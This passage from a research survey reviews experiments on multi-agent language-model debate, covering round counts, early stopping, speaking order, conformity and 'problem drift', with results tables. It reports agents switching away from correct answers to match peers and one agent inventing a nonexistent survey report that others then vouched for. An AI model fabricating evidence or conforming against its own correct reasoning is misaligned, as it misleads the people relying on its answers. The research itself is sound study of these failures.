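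Neither trend is strong, and the thesis describes the results for rounds as quite noisy. Each extra agent adds a vote, which could raise accuracy even if the discussion doesn't help. An extra round adds no votes and pushes older messages out of the agents' two-round memory, so by round ten no agent can see the original answers. The results might differ if agents could see the whole transcript, though they would have much more to read.

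A related experiment tested whether reviewing a finished answer once more improves it. Agents rejected 99% of irrelevant answers and 75% of wrong ones that the researchers had planted. When they rejected and replaced the group's real answer, however, the results did not improve, and on StrategyQA and SQuAD the replacement made them worse in 3% of cases. Agents also objected less often after reading the discussion that had produced the answer, which cut the rate of objections on StrategyQA by 60%.

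Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, varied the number of exchanges on questions about social etiquette. The agents read 2,633 short stories about social behaviour in 75 countries and decide whether the behaviour is acceptable there, given a relevant rule of etiquette. Llama-3 8B and Gemma-2 9B first answer independently, then comment on each other's answers and decide again. If they still disagree, a larger model, Gemma-2 27B, reads the debate and makes the final decision.

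| Accuracy (%) after this many exchanges | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 79.7 | 79.3 | 79.5 | 78.5 | 79.5 |
| Gemma-2 | 76.7 | 76.3 | 77.9 | 77.7 | 78.1 |
| Llama-3 | 66.5 | 61.4 | 63.7 | 64.6 | 63.1 |

Final accuracy is highest with one exchange, but the final scores are all within 1.2 points, and each has a standard error of about 0.8, so further exchanges probably made no difference. Over the five exchanges, however, Gemma gained a little and Llama lost a little, which Ki and colleagues attribute to discussions in which Llama got stuck in a loop.

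The final score may also stay steady because of the judge, Gemma-2 27B, which scores 79.2% when it answers the questions alone, about the same as the debate after any number of exchanges. Repeating self-correction did improve scores, with three passes taking Llama from 65.7% to 68.9% and Gemma-2 9B from 72.5% to 74.6%.

### Discussions that run until the agents agree

Most practical systems don't need a fixed number of rounds, because they can stop once everyone agrees. *Multi-Agent Large Language Models for Conversational Task-Solving* (Becker, 2024) was an early study of how long agreement takes. Three copies of Llama 3 70B with expert personas talked until all three accepted a draft. After five rounds a majority was enough, and after seven the discussion ended even without a majority.

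The three agents agreed quickly. Many discussions ended after one message from each, because the other two agents accepted the first one's draft. Most of the rest ended by round three. Agreement took an average of 4.79 messages when every agent could read every message and 7.00 when each could read only the message before its own, with answers of about the same quality.

Becker then sorted the questions by how many rounds the agents had needed and compared the group's score with a single agent's on the same questions. Each cell below gives the single agent's score, then the group's. The scores for translations and summaries measure overlap with a reference text.

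| Task | One round | Two or three rounds | Four or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 57.8 / 62.2 | 56.9 / 62.8 | 44.6 / 69.1 |
| Ethical questions | 82.9 / 93.5 | 79.1 / 86.5 | 76.5 / 47.1 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 51.6 / 45.1 | 52.7 / 49.7 | 41.4 / 45.4 |
| Translation | 38.1 / 34.8 | 38.1 / 23.8 | 36.6 / 21.0 |
| Summaries | 28.3 / 28.5 | 27.9 / 27.3 | 27.0 / 23.5 |

Becker concluded that agents spend longer on harder questions, and that long discussions improve reasoning but make translations and ethical answers worse. One explanation he gave is problem drift, in which the discussion gradually moves away from the task.

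The columns do not show how a longer discussion would affect the answer to the same question, because the experiment did not assign discussion lengths. A discussion continued because the agents disagreed, and whatever caused the disagreement could also have caused the bad answer. The drop on ethical questions may also rest on very few cases. The test had 115 questions, and 76.5% and 47.1% match 13 and 8 right answers out of 17, rounded.

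The single agent's low scores also make the gain on StrategyQA hard to interpret. It scored 44.6% on the questions that took longest, which is worse than guessing on yes-or-no questions. It scored 56.9% on the whole test, whereas the same model scored 78.2% in later experiments by Kaesberg and colleagues, who used the same software. Perhaps many of the single agent's answers in the earlier study were unusable and discussion repaired them. In the later experiments, consensus discussion added only 1.3 points to the single agent's score.

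#### How much of this later work confirmed

The best-supported finding is that agents agree quickly. Kaesberg and colleagues also found this, with 59.5% of MMLU discussions reaching unanimity in the first round, but their result isn't fully independent of Becker's work because he co-authored the paper and they used his framework. In an unrelated system, Vamosi and Forkert's two reasoning models also agreed immediately on most causal questions.

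A 2026 system described below provides independent support for the link between difficulty and length, since its accuracy was much lower on questions on which two models disagreed. The claim that long discussions improve reasoning has less support. Becker found this benefit on StrategyQA, but when Kaesberg and colleagues set the length of discussion themselves, accuracy on that task drifted down.

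In the older translation experiment by Liang and colleagues, forcing debates past the first round lowered quality, as it did in Becker's. No other experiment here confirms the collapse on ethical questions. The closest comparison is the etiquette test by Ki and colleagues, where scores stayed flat over five exchanges.

#### Longer messages

Becker also checked whether agents agree more with longer messages. On most tasks, message length had little or no relation to how many agents agreed. Summarization was an exception, with a correlation of 0.17. This effect is weak, but it is undesirable because the task asks for a single sentence. Becker suggests that a longer summary has room for something acceptable to each agent.

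An agent's place in the discussion affected how much it wrote. In one arrangement, a central agent talked to two others that could not see each other's messages. On translation, where a typical message had about 129 tokens, the central agent's messages were on average 26 tokens longer than the others'. Discussions with more text in total tended to score slightly worse, but this mostly reflects the low scores of discussions that took many rounds.

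### Three patterns behind an average

The effect of extra rounds takes at least three forms:

- *Saturation.* Accuracy levels off, as it did in the etiquette test. Tillmann lists several earlier studies in which this happens after three to five rounds.
- *Decline.* Accuracy peaks and then falls. Among the studies in Tillmann's review, one has its peak at round two and two others at about round four. The small models that Choi and colleagues tested also got worse as the number of exchanges rose from two to five.
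- *Late benefit.* Easy questions gain nothing after the first round or two, while some hard ones still improve. Tillmann credits Liang and colleagues with this observation, and Becker's StrategyQA scores would be another example if they hold up.

An average score over a whole test can't distinguish these patterns when they occur together. Suppose a test has 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones, and after one round the agents answer 72 easy questions and 6 hard ones correctly. After three more rounds, four of the correct easy answers have become wrong and four of the wrong hard answers have become correct. The score is still 78%, which looks like saturation. The agents would have scored 82% if they had stopped after one round on the easy questions and continued on the hard ones.

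Such a mixture is plausible because agents that are nearly always right have few wrong answers to correct and many right answers that discussion could make wrong, as the model in *PACE* predicts. Researchers could check for it by reporting how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong in each round, separately for easy and hard questions. Published results rarely allow this check. Tillmann notes that many studies stop at three or four rounds and that many give no standard errors.

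### Stopping early and discussing only disputed questions

Questions don't come labeled by difficulty, so systems usually use disagreement among the agents as a substitute. The simplest rule ends a discussion when all agents give the same answer. Tillmann describes another rule, in which an agent leaves the discussion once it has given the same answer twice and the rest continue.

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *HCP-MAD*, combine several such rules in one system:

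1. Two different models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, answer independently. If they agree, that is the final answer.
2. If they disagree, they criticise each other's reasoning over several rounds until they agree. The debate also ends if they swap answers twice in a row, or if both repeat their conflicting answers twice in a row.
3. If the debate fails, more agents vote. Some answer from scratch, and a larger number first read a summary of the debate. The independent agents' votes count for more if they are unanimous.

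On MMLU, the stages divided the questions as follows.

| Stage that gave the answer | Share of questions (%) | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers agreed | 80.1 | 92.2 | 980 |
| Debate | 14.3 | 64.3 | 5,695 |
| Vote by more agents | 5.6 | 62.2 | 6,736 |

Over six tests, the system averaged 82.5% with 2,137 tokens per question. Standard discussion among copies of Qwen averaged 79.0% with 6,111 tokens. DOWN, an earlier system that starts a discussion only when triggered, reached 80.1% with 2,638 tokens when Liu and colleagues ran it with the same two models.

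They also switched off parts of the system one at a time, which shows more directly what each rule saves.

| Version | MMLU (%) | Tokens | GPQA (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 86.30 | 1,977 | 54.04 | 3,724 |
| Debate even if the first answers agree | 86.36 | 3,951 | 51.52 | 5,625 |
| No stop for swaps or deadlock | 86.02 | 2,753 | 51.52 | 4,180 |
| No debate, straight to the vote | 83.58 | 6,609 | 54.55 | 6,238 |
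| Copies of one model | 82.77 | 2,158 | 47.98 | 3,403 |

Stopping when the first answers agree halves the number of tokens used on MMLU without lowering accuracy. Ending hopeless debates saves another 28% on MMLU and 11% on GPQA. The differences in accuracy on GPQA are less certain, because the version tested has only 198 questions, so 2.5 points is about five questions.

Raising the limit from two rounds to four and then six did little to improve accuracy, which was 86.02%, 86.30% and 86.30% on MMLU and 55.05%, 54.04% and 50.00% on GPQA. Liu and colleagues prefer four rounds for both tests, but two rounds did slightly better on GPQA. Since only disputed questions are debated, these figures show no sign that later rounds help on hard questions. The drop on GPQA between four and six rounds is only eight questions, so it isn't good evidence that longer debates reduce accuracy.

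Part of the system's advantage comes from using two models. With copies of one model, it scored 82.77% on MMLU, hardly more than the 82.56% that Qwen scored with an ordinary vote among its own answers. Averaged over all six tests, that vote scored 78.1% and used 1,376 tokens, fewer than the full system. Liu and colleagues do not report a vote that mixes the two models and uses the same number of tokens, which would be harder to beat.

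Stopping on agreement also prevents debate from correcting wrong answers that the models share at the start. On MMLU, 7.8% of the answers on which the two models initially agreed were wrong, and these made up nearly half of the system's errors. The risk is probably greater among copies of one model, since Bertalanič and Fortuna's 30 agents gave many unanimous but wrong answers.

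## Experiments that vary who speaks first

In a sequential discussion, only the first speaker answers without having read another agent's message. When three agents talk for four rounds, that first answer can influence all 11 messages that follow. If early answers have extra influence, as the cascade models predict, the same agents should reach different conclusions when they speak in a different order.

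In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) tested the effect of speaking order in groups of two weaker agents and one stronger one. Both weaker agents ran on the same model, one of five that included GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Scout. The stronger agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 3 Flash, giving ten model pairings. Each group discussed the same 798 multiple-choice questions twice, once with the stronger agent speaking first and once with it speaking last. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, GPQA, AQuA-RAT (algebra word problems) and SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines). Agents read the whole transcript before each turn, and the group's final answer was the majority answer in round four.

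### Whose answer the group adopts

Xu and colleagues measured influence by first having each model answer every question alone. A question counts if the two models disagreed and the group ended on one of their two answers. The stronger agent's influence is the percentage of these questions on which the group chose its answer. Here is an invented example:

| Question | Stronger model alone | Weaker model alone | Group | Result |
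|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | H | B | stronger agent prevails |
| 2 | C | A | A | weaker agents prevail |
| 3 | E | B | E | stronger agent prevails |
| 4 | D | D | D | not counted, no disagreement |
| 5 | A | E | F | not counted, third answer |

The stronger agent prevails on two of the three questions that count, so its influence is 67%, regardless of which answers are right. In the real discussions, about 45% of the questions counted.

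Ten pairs of models and four tests give 40 matched comparisons between the two orders. The last column gives the standard deviation of the difference across these comparisons.

| | Stronger agent last | Stronger agent first | Mean difference | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence (%) | 58.83 | 79.84 | 21.01 | 13.22 |
| Accuracy (%) | 66.43 | 68.78 | 2.34 | 2.94 |

Speaking first raised the stronger agent's influence in all 40 comparisons, by 0.1 to 58.5 points. Accuracy rose in 30, fell in eight and stayed the same in two. The average accuracy gain was largest on SuperGPQA, at 4.65 points, compared with 1.1 on MMLU-Pro. All ten pairs improved on SuperGPQA.

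The change in accuracy is much smaller because a 21-point shift on 45% of the questions changes the answer to only about 9% of all questions. On some of those the weaker agents were right, and on others both sides were wrong. The eight falls in accuracy are weak evidence that the stronger agent should sometimes speak last, because sampling alone would produce a spread of nearly three points in tests of this size if the two orders differed in correctness on one question in six.

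The advantage of speaking first is smaller when the gap in accuracy between the agents is large. At the average gap of 21 points, having the stronger agent speak first adds 21 points to its influence. At a gap of 31 points, the fitted model predicts an increase of about 17 points.

The effect that Xu and colleagues call "first-speaker bias" may combine deference to the first speaker with deference to a small majority. An agent that speaks first answers independently, while one that speaks last has usually just read two copies of another model agreeing with each other. Placing the stronger agent in the middle, which the experiment did not do, would help to separate the two influences.

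Even when it spoke last, the stronger agent did far better than it would in a vote without discussion, where two copies of the weaker model would nearly always outvote it. In both orders, the discussion was also more accurate than a single answer from the stronger model, which was right 62.32% of the time. But that answer came from a prompt asking for a very brief explanation, while the discussion had 12 messages. The experiment didn't test a vote over several answers from the stronger model, so it doesn't show that adding weaker agents is worth the extra computation.

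### Telling the last speaker to resist

Xu and colleagues then kept the stronger agent last and tried to restore its influence with personality prompts. For low agreeableness, they told an agent to challenge flaws in the others' reasoning and keep its answer unless it met strong counter-evidence. For high agreeableness, they told an agent to accommodate the others and move towards compromise. The table shows changes in percentage points from the same speaking order without these prompts. Brackets give the spread over the 40 comparisons, where the paper reports it.

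| Instruction | Stronger agent's influence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger agent less agreeable | +9.55 (6.89) | +1.64 (3.42) |
| Stronger agent more agreeable | −11.07 (8.13) | −5.13 (2.86) |
| Weaker agents more agreeable | +3.76 (5.33) | −0.02 (2.49) |
| Weaker agents less agreeable | −4.84 (9.77) | −2.42 (4.11) |
| Stronger less, weaker more agreeable | +12.60 | +0.80 |

Making the stronger agent less agreeable recovered a little under half of the influence it lost by speaking last and about 70% of the lost accuracy. Making the weaker agents more agreeable recovered little influence and no accuracy.

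One recorded discussion suggests why. The question was how engineers choose the profile of a key, the small piece of metal that locks a wheel to a shaft. Alone, the stronger model correctly answered that it depends on the diameter of the shaft. In the discussion, both weaker agents first said that it depends on the thickness of the key, and the stronger agent immediately agreed. It never stated its own answer, so the weaker agents could not have adopted it even if they had been more agreeable. When instructed to resist, the stronger agent gave the right answer and explained what was wrong with the other one, and both weaker agents switched in round two.

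Xu and colleagues add that very accommodating partners may give up their own correct answers. When they combined both instructions, the stronger agent had more influence than with its own instruction alone, but accuracy was lower, at 67.23% compared with 68.08%. This fits their explanation, but a gap of less than one percentage point is weak evidence for it.

Another possible explanation is that any personality prompt makes an agent slightly less influential. In a second set of prompts, telling either side to be more or less extraverted reduced that side's influence by three to four points. The weaker agents lost 3.76 points when told to be agreeable, no more than they lost with either extraversion prompt, so the request to be agreeable may have had no effect of its own.

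Agents prompted to be highly extraverted also generally wrote longer justifications. The agreeableness prompts had no consistent effect on length, so a less agreeable agent does not seem to gain influence by writing more.

The remedy probably depends on the explicit instruction to resist changing an answer. In a smaller test with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, the prompt only asked the stronger agent to behave like someone low in agreeableness. Accuracy was 74.2%, about the same as the 74.4% this pair averaged with no personality prompt. When the stronger model is known, a simpler solution is to let it speak first, which gave 68.78% accuracy without special instructions.

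### Debates between equals

When agents differ in ability, it is hard to tell how much of an agent's influence comes from its place in the speaking order. In *Beyond Inefficiency*, Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold (2026) ran thousands of debates in which two agents argued opposite sides of a controversial topic until one convinced the other. They ran the experiment with three models, and the agent that spoke first won 68–69% of the time with Llama 3.1 405B, 66% with GPT-OSS 120B, and 58–62% with Mistral 24B. The first speaker had an advantage whether it argued for or against the proposition, so the result was not simply due to first speakers having the easier side. The researchers made one agent abusive in many of the debates, but they report that the first speaker's advantage held with and without the abuse.

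These topics have no correct answers, so the result is about persuasion rather than accuracy. The advantage of speaking first may also depend on whether the agents all use the same model. In *NomicLaw* (2025), a simulation of law-making, the first proposer's rule prevailed in 25% of runs with copies of one model and 12% of runs with a mix of models. These percentages are hard to interpret without the rate expected by chance, which depends on how many agents made proposals.

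Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had four agents with different roles, all running on the same model, decide in sequence whether to approve a loan. The last agent made the binding decision, yet across all 24 possible orders, approval rates were lowest when the risk manager spoke first and highest when the data scientist did. Bajaj and colleagues also report that large models almost never overturned an earlier decision, which they interpret as a cascade. But large models might also agree more often when they judge the same application independently.

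### When early differences fade

A first speaker can also influence a discussion without determining how it ends. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) had a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent discuss four political topics. The agents gave opening statements, argued for ten rounds and gave closing statements. Another model rated the attitude in each statement from 1 to 7.

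Bandaru and colleagues tried all six speaking orders of a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent. Order had a statistically significant effect on average attitudes in the discussions of abortion, climate change and gun violence, but they report no such effect for illegal immigration. The effect appeared mainly in the opening statements and first rounds. All three agents leaned further right when the Republican spoke first, and further left when the Democrat did. By the closing statements, attitudes were about the same whether a partisan or the neutral agent had opened. In their main experiments, the neutral agent spoke first.

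The agents' personas may explain why the effect faded here. A Republican agent is instructed throughout the debate to be a Republican, so it can return to Republican positions after an early concession, whereas an agent answering an exam question has no instruction to return to the answer it would have given alone. The closing statements may also have contributed. In a separate test, agents' attitudes shifted more at the end when they were told that the debate was closing than when they were asked for another ordinary turn. Some of the convergence could therefore come from the announcement rather than from ten rounds of argument.

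### When the last speaker writes the answer

Xu and colleagues used a vote, which gives every position the same formal power. The last position matters more if the agent in it produces the final answer alone. In *Everyone Contributes!* (2025), three models of different sizes, the smallest called Smol, each spoke once, in a chain. The table gives the percentage of right answers when each agent could see only part of the earlier discussion.

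| Order | Exam questions | School maths |
|---|---|---|
| Smol, Qwen, Llama | 76 | 91 |
| Smol, Llama, Qwen | 75 | 95 |
| Qwen, Smol, Llama | 74 | 91 |
| Llama, Smol, Qwen | 78 | 93 |
| Qwen, Llama, Smol | 56 | 66 |
| Llama, Qwen, Smol | 48 | 71 |

Starting with the smallest model did no visible harm, but ending with it lowered accuracy by about 20 points or more. Putting the strongest agent first therefore makes sense when the agents vote after several rounds, but it could lower accuracy in a single pass where the last agent writes up the result.

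An opening message can also determine how the agents work. In *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), two agents had to solve a maze together. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.77 when o3 started and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. In one run that GPT-4.1-mini started, o3 partly copied its partner's way of describing the maze and stopped trying to establish the whole map, although it had done so when working with another copy of itself.

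### The order of answers within a prompt

Speaking order is different from the order in which the script lists finished answers in a simultaneous discussion, because reordering that list doesn't change the wording of the answers in it.

Zhang and colleagues found that answers near the end of the list had more influence. They had ten agents answer independently and then exchange answers once. In one version, they used the answer key to put all the right answers last. Compared with the usual fixed order, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 70.4% to 81.8% on logic puzzles and from 64.8% to 76.0% on questions about geometric shapes. Stronger models gained less. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 87.2% to 90.4% on the logic puzzles and did not improve on competition maths.

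An answer's position can increase its influence just as much when the answer is wrong. For three logic puzzles, Zhang and colleagues collected 40 right and 40 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-7B and gave the model all 80 to read. Each cell shows the percentage of the model's subsequent answers that were correct.

| Order of the 80 answers | Puzzle 1 | Puzzle 2 | Puzzle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers first, wrong ones last | 0 | 4 | 2 |
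| Wrong answers first, right ones last | 94 | 100 | 78 |
| Alternating | 56 | 44 | 14 |

This case is extreme because it has far more answers than most discussions produce, and all the answers on one side are grouped together. Random ordering gave about the same accuracy as a fixed order in the ordinary ten-agent discussions.

Because the correct answer is unknown in real use, Zhang and colleagues also tried putting the answer with the most support last. This usually helped, but it requires counting votes, and majority voting alone sometimes did as well. With a small DeepSeek reasoning model, the new order raised discussion's score on logic puzzles from 76.0% to 85.2%, while majority voting scored 86.8%. With Qwen2.5-7B, the reordered discussion beat voting on the same task, 72.0% to 60.2%.

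Whether earlier or later answers carry more weight seems to depend on both the model and the task. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini compared pairs of answers and preferred the one listed first on 21 of 29 questions, although the same model had benefited from right answers placed last in the test by Zhang and colleagues. GPT-4.1-mini showed no clear preference overall. In *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024), an older model, GPT-3.5, favoured the side that spoke last when it judged finished debates.

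In small groups, an answer's position in the prompt may hardly matter. *Who Convinced Whom?* tested three models in groups of three, moving an agent's own earlier answer from after the other agents' answers to before them. This changed the odds that the agent would choose that answer by at most about 3%. Labelling another agent's text as the reader's own had a much larger effect, multiplying the odds in favour of that text by 2.1 to 3.7.

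### Why the first speaker and the last item can both have an advantage

Listing order affects how much weight an agent gives to existing texts, while speaking order also affects what those texts contain. In the arithmetic example, if B accepts A's answer of 47, the last message C reads repeats that answer, so giving more weight to the last message still favours A.

An example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose that A and B would disagree if they worked alone, and that B adopts A's answer 70% of the time. C has no view of its own and, when the two messages differ, follows the later one two times out of three. The probability that C ends up with A's answer is then 0.7 + 0.3 × ⅓ = 0.8. A usually prevails by speaking first, even though the later message has more influence on C. If A and B had written independently and the script had listed A's answer first, C would have followed A only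 a third of the time.

The labelling result suggests how an early answer could persist. Once B has accepted 47, it sees that number in later rounds as its own previous answer and gives it extra weight. To measure the listing effect separately, researchers could take the finished messages from a sequential discussion, shuffle them, and ask a new agent for an answer. Any difference between the shuffled versions would come from position alone, because the messages would be the same.

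## Transcript studies: how groups abandon right answers and lose the task

A group's accuracy can fall because agents give up right answers or because they stop working on the question they were given. The final score looks the same either way, so several researchers have followed answers from round to round and read the messages in between.

### Right answers that do not survive discussion

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, formed all ten possible groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which alone scored 74.8%, 57.0% and 41.6% on common-sense questions. The agents answered independently, then twice read one another's answers and revised their own. Each group answered 100 questions per task in each of five runs. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a majority vote before the first exchange and after the last.

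| Group | Common sense | Exam questions | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| 1 of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
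| 3 Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| 3 Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |

Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 cases, including all ten on common sense. Results were best on school maths, where six groups improved. That fits the hypothesis that discussion works better when agents can check one another's calculations.

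The evidence that a weak agent can lower the score of a stronger majority comes mainly from groups of two Llamas and one Mistral. These groups lost between 6.8 and 8.2 points on each of the three tasks, about twice as much as groups of three Llamas, and scored below a single Llama on every task. Groups of two GPT agents and one Mistral lost at most 2.2 points, and the loss on any one task could be due to chance.

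Wynn and colleagues also tracked accuracy by round and counted how answers changed. In many groups, accuracy fell as the discussion went on, most clearly on common sense and exam questions. In both exchanges, agents in almost every group changed right answers to wrong ones more often than wrong answers to right ones. Ferreira and colleagues found the reverse across 23 models.

The model in *PACE* can explain a surplus of harmful changes when most answers start out right. The Mistral groups are stronger evidence that agents abandon right answers more readily than wrong ones, because most of their answers start out wrong. Mistral alone gets about a third of the exam questions right, so three copies begin with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. For accuracy to fall from there, agents must abandon right answers at no less than about twice the rate at which they correct wrong ones.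 But the group's final accuracy of 24.4% is close to what guessing among four options would give, so unreadable answers may have contributed to the drop.

The way ties are counted also affects the comparison. Mistral solves 34.2% of the maths problems alone, yet two Mistrals and one GPT score 90.2% before discussion. That is possible only if a three-way split usually counts as GPT's answer. If the two Mistrals then give the same wrong number after discussion, the group's answer goes from right to wrong, even if GPT never changed its own.

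### Conformity and bad arguments

Wynn and colleagues suspect that many harmful changes are cases of conformity, in which an agent changes its answer to match the others without a good reason. In one example, the question was what else a concert hall can be used for. GPT-4o-mini correctly chose "theater" in a message that refers to the other agents' reasoning, so it held this answer after at least one exchange. In its next message, it still called theater a strong candidate but switched to "university building" because another agent had stressed how versatile concert halls are.

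Another example looks more like a reasoning error. The problem was to find how much more likely a die is to show more than 3 than to show two even numbers in a row. GPT-4o-mini first subtracted 25% from 50% and got the right answer, 25. After reading the other agents' messages, it gave the second even number a probability of 2/6, as if the first had been removed from the die, and answered 33.33. Wynn and colleagues print only the messages of the agent that changed its answer, so a reader can't tell whether it copied the false step or made the mistake itself.

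They suggest that the cause may be training on human ratings, which can reward models for agreeing with people. They did not test this, for example by comparing models before and after such training. They may also have encouraged changes by prompting each agent for "an updated answer" rather than its best answer. Agents can also conform without any tendency to please. In Estornell and Liu's model, an agent gives in because it counts every repetition of an answer as new evidence.

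Two experiments help separate these explanations. In the first, by Agarwal and Khanna and cited by Wynn and colleagues, one agent calmly stated a true answer while another defended a false one with confidence and emotion. The judge model often picked the false answer, even though no majority supported it. Li and colleagues, who ran the SIMAS experiments on group size, report that in the second, by Shehata and Li, agents went along with a group's consensus even when their own working had reached the right answer.

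### Measuring problem drift

Becker's 2024 study suggested that long discussions drift from their task. *Stay Focused* (Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2025) measured this by having three copies of Llama 3.1 70B talk for seven rounds. The agents had expert personas and saw only the previous round's messages and the group's current answer. They voted after every round, so the researchers could score an answer each time.

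Their measure, FOCUS, is the score after one round minus the score after the round before. Suppose a group answers an exam question correctly in rounds one and two, incorrectly in rounds three and four, and correctly again in round five. Its scores are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 1, so FOCUS is 0, −1, 0 and +1 for rounds two to five. The discussion has problem drift when these values add up to less than zero, meaning the current answer scores lower than the first one. It has recovered when the total returns to zero or above, as it does here in round five.

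The table gives percentages of discussions, except in the third column, which gives the percentage of drifting discussions that recovered.

| Task | Drifted at some point | Recovered | Better in round 7 than in round 1 | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 88.6 | 19.8 | 26.5 | 69.5 |
| Translation | 76.3 | 8.5 | 13.2 | 69.9 |
| One-sentence summaries | 74.6 | 19.0 | 37.9 | 54.1 |
| Following instructions | 20.8 | 44.7 | 6.1 | 11.8 |
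| Pronoun puzzles | 14.9 | 39.4 | 6.8 | 8.6 |
| Algebra word problems | 8.4 | 39.1 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| StrategyQA | 6.6 | 18.5 | 3.7 | 5.8 |

Becker and colleagues summarise these results as drift in 76–89% of discussions on writing tasks, though the table's lowest figure for writing is slightly below 76%, and in 7–21% of discussions on the other tasks. The high rate for writing is weaker evidence than it seems, because scores for texts can move by tiny amounts and any drop below the first score counts as drift. A score that was equally likely to rise or fall after each round would drop below its starting point at least once in six steps about 77% of the time.

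Better evidence of decline is that 714 translations finished with a lower score than they started with, and only 135 with a higher one. Random changes in score would produce equal numbers.

Readers might not notice the decline. One group translated a German sentence whose reference translation was "To give such a statement would be arrogant and presumptuous." In round three the agents wrote "To make such a statement would be arrogant and condescending", and in round four they replaced "statement" with "assertion" and "arrogant" with "presumptuous". The score for matching word sequences in the reference fell from 56.59 to 0, though an English reader might find the second version just as good.

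On questions with one right answer, drift is rarer but makes the whole answer wrong. In MMLU-Pro, 97 discussions went from right to wrong between the first round and the last, and 45 went from wrong to right. The two counts were much closer on graduate-level science (59 and 55) and algebra (36 and 29), where discussion resembles the fair game in the theory of Choi and colleagues.

The losses from drift were largest in the early rounds. Average accuracy on MMLU-Pro dropped by 2.3 points in round two, by 1.0 in round three and by 0.3 to 0.6 in each later round. Many practical systems would have stopped before most of the later losses, because the agents first agreed within two rounds in 99% of discussions.

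### What eight experts found in the messages

Becker and colleagues had eight human experts read excerpts from 170 drifting discussions and label what went wrong. Each excerpt contained the three messages from the round in which the score fell and the three from the round before. The experts could choose more than one label.

| Problem | Discussions | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of progress | 60 | 35 |
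| Poor feedback | 45 | 26 |
| Lack of clarity, including overanalysis | 43 | 25 |
| Not doing the task as instructed | 35 | 21 |
| Missing or invented knowledge | 28 | 16 |
| Logical error | 28 | 16 |
| Poor engagement with other agents | 25 | 15 |
| Language error | 23 | 14 |
| Another error | 8 | 5 |
| None of these | 29 | 17 |

Repetition alone can't lower a score, because the score falls only if the answer changes. Becker and colleagues suggest that agents with nothing new to say start proposing small changes, some of which make the answer worse. Their instruction to "improve the current solution" probably contributed, since every agent received it even after the group had agreed on a right answer. The experts also didn't read any discussions that had stayed on track, where lack of progress may be just as common, particularly when agents must keep talking for seven rounds.

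One discussion about *Jane Eyre* shows how a needless refinement can spread. Three agents had to say how the housekeeper, Mrs Fairfax, differs from the narrator, and all agreed on the right option, that she takes people more at face value. In the next round, one agent called this answer accurate but lacking in nuance and proposed that she is "more reserved in her observations". A second agent repeated the argument, and the group adopted the wrong option.

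In another case, an agent made up evidence. The question asked what percentage of Chinese children aged 13 to 15 had been in a physical fight at school, and the group had chosen the right answer, 19%. An agent playing a health researcher then cited a 2015 survey report that gave 29%, but no such report exists. An agent playing a World Health Organization analyst vouched for it, and in the next round the agent playing a statistician also accepted 29%. None of the agents could look anything up, so the second agent's confirmation added no evidence.

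### Detecting and repairing drift

Calculating FOCUS requires an answer key, which a working system does not have. Becker and colleagues therefore had another copy of the model compare each round's answer with the previous one and judge whether it had got worse. On MMLU-Pro, this judge detected 57% of the drifts, but only 15% of the cases it flagged were real drifts.

The figure is low because drift is rare in any single round. The reported rates imply about 24 real drifts in 1,000 pairs of successive answers. The judge would flag 14 of them, along with 78 pairs in which the answer had not got worse. Its overall accuracy is 91%, lower than the almost 98% that a detector would reach by never flagging drift.

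The researchers tried two repairs, rerunning the bad round and adding a fourth agent that reads a list of common errors and advises the group. When the answer key triggered the repairs, rerunning the round cut the number of drifting discussions from 49.0 to 35.7 out of 373 (27%), averaged over three runs, and the adviser cut it to 39.7 (19%). With the weaker Qwen2-7B, the adviser cut the number by 31%. Because the answer key selected only rounds that had gone badly, rerunning them would often help by chance alone.

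With the imperfect judge, rerunning rounds reduced Llama's accuracy loss over seven rounds from 4.65 points to 2.59, and the adviser reduced Qwen's from 3.66 to 0.08. Neither repair made the long discussion more accurate than its first round, so stopping after that round would have taken less compute and been at least as accurate. Becker and colleagues object that early stopping gives up the discussions that later improve, but on MMLU-Pro more than twice as many discussions got worse as improved.

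### Three agents and one polynomial

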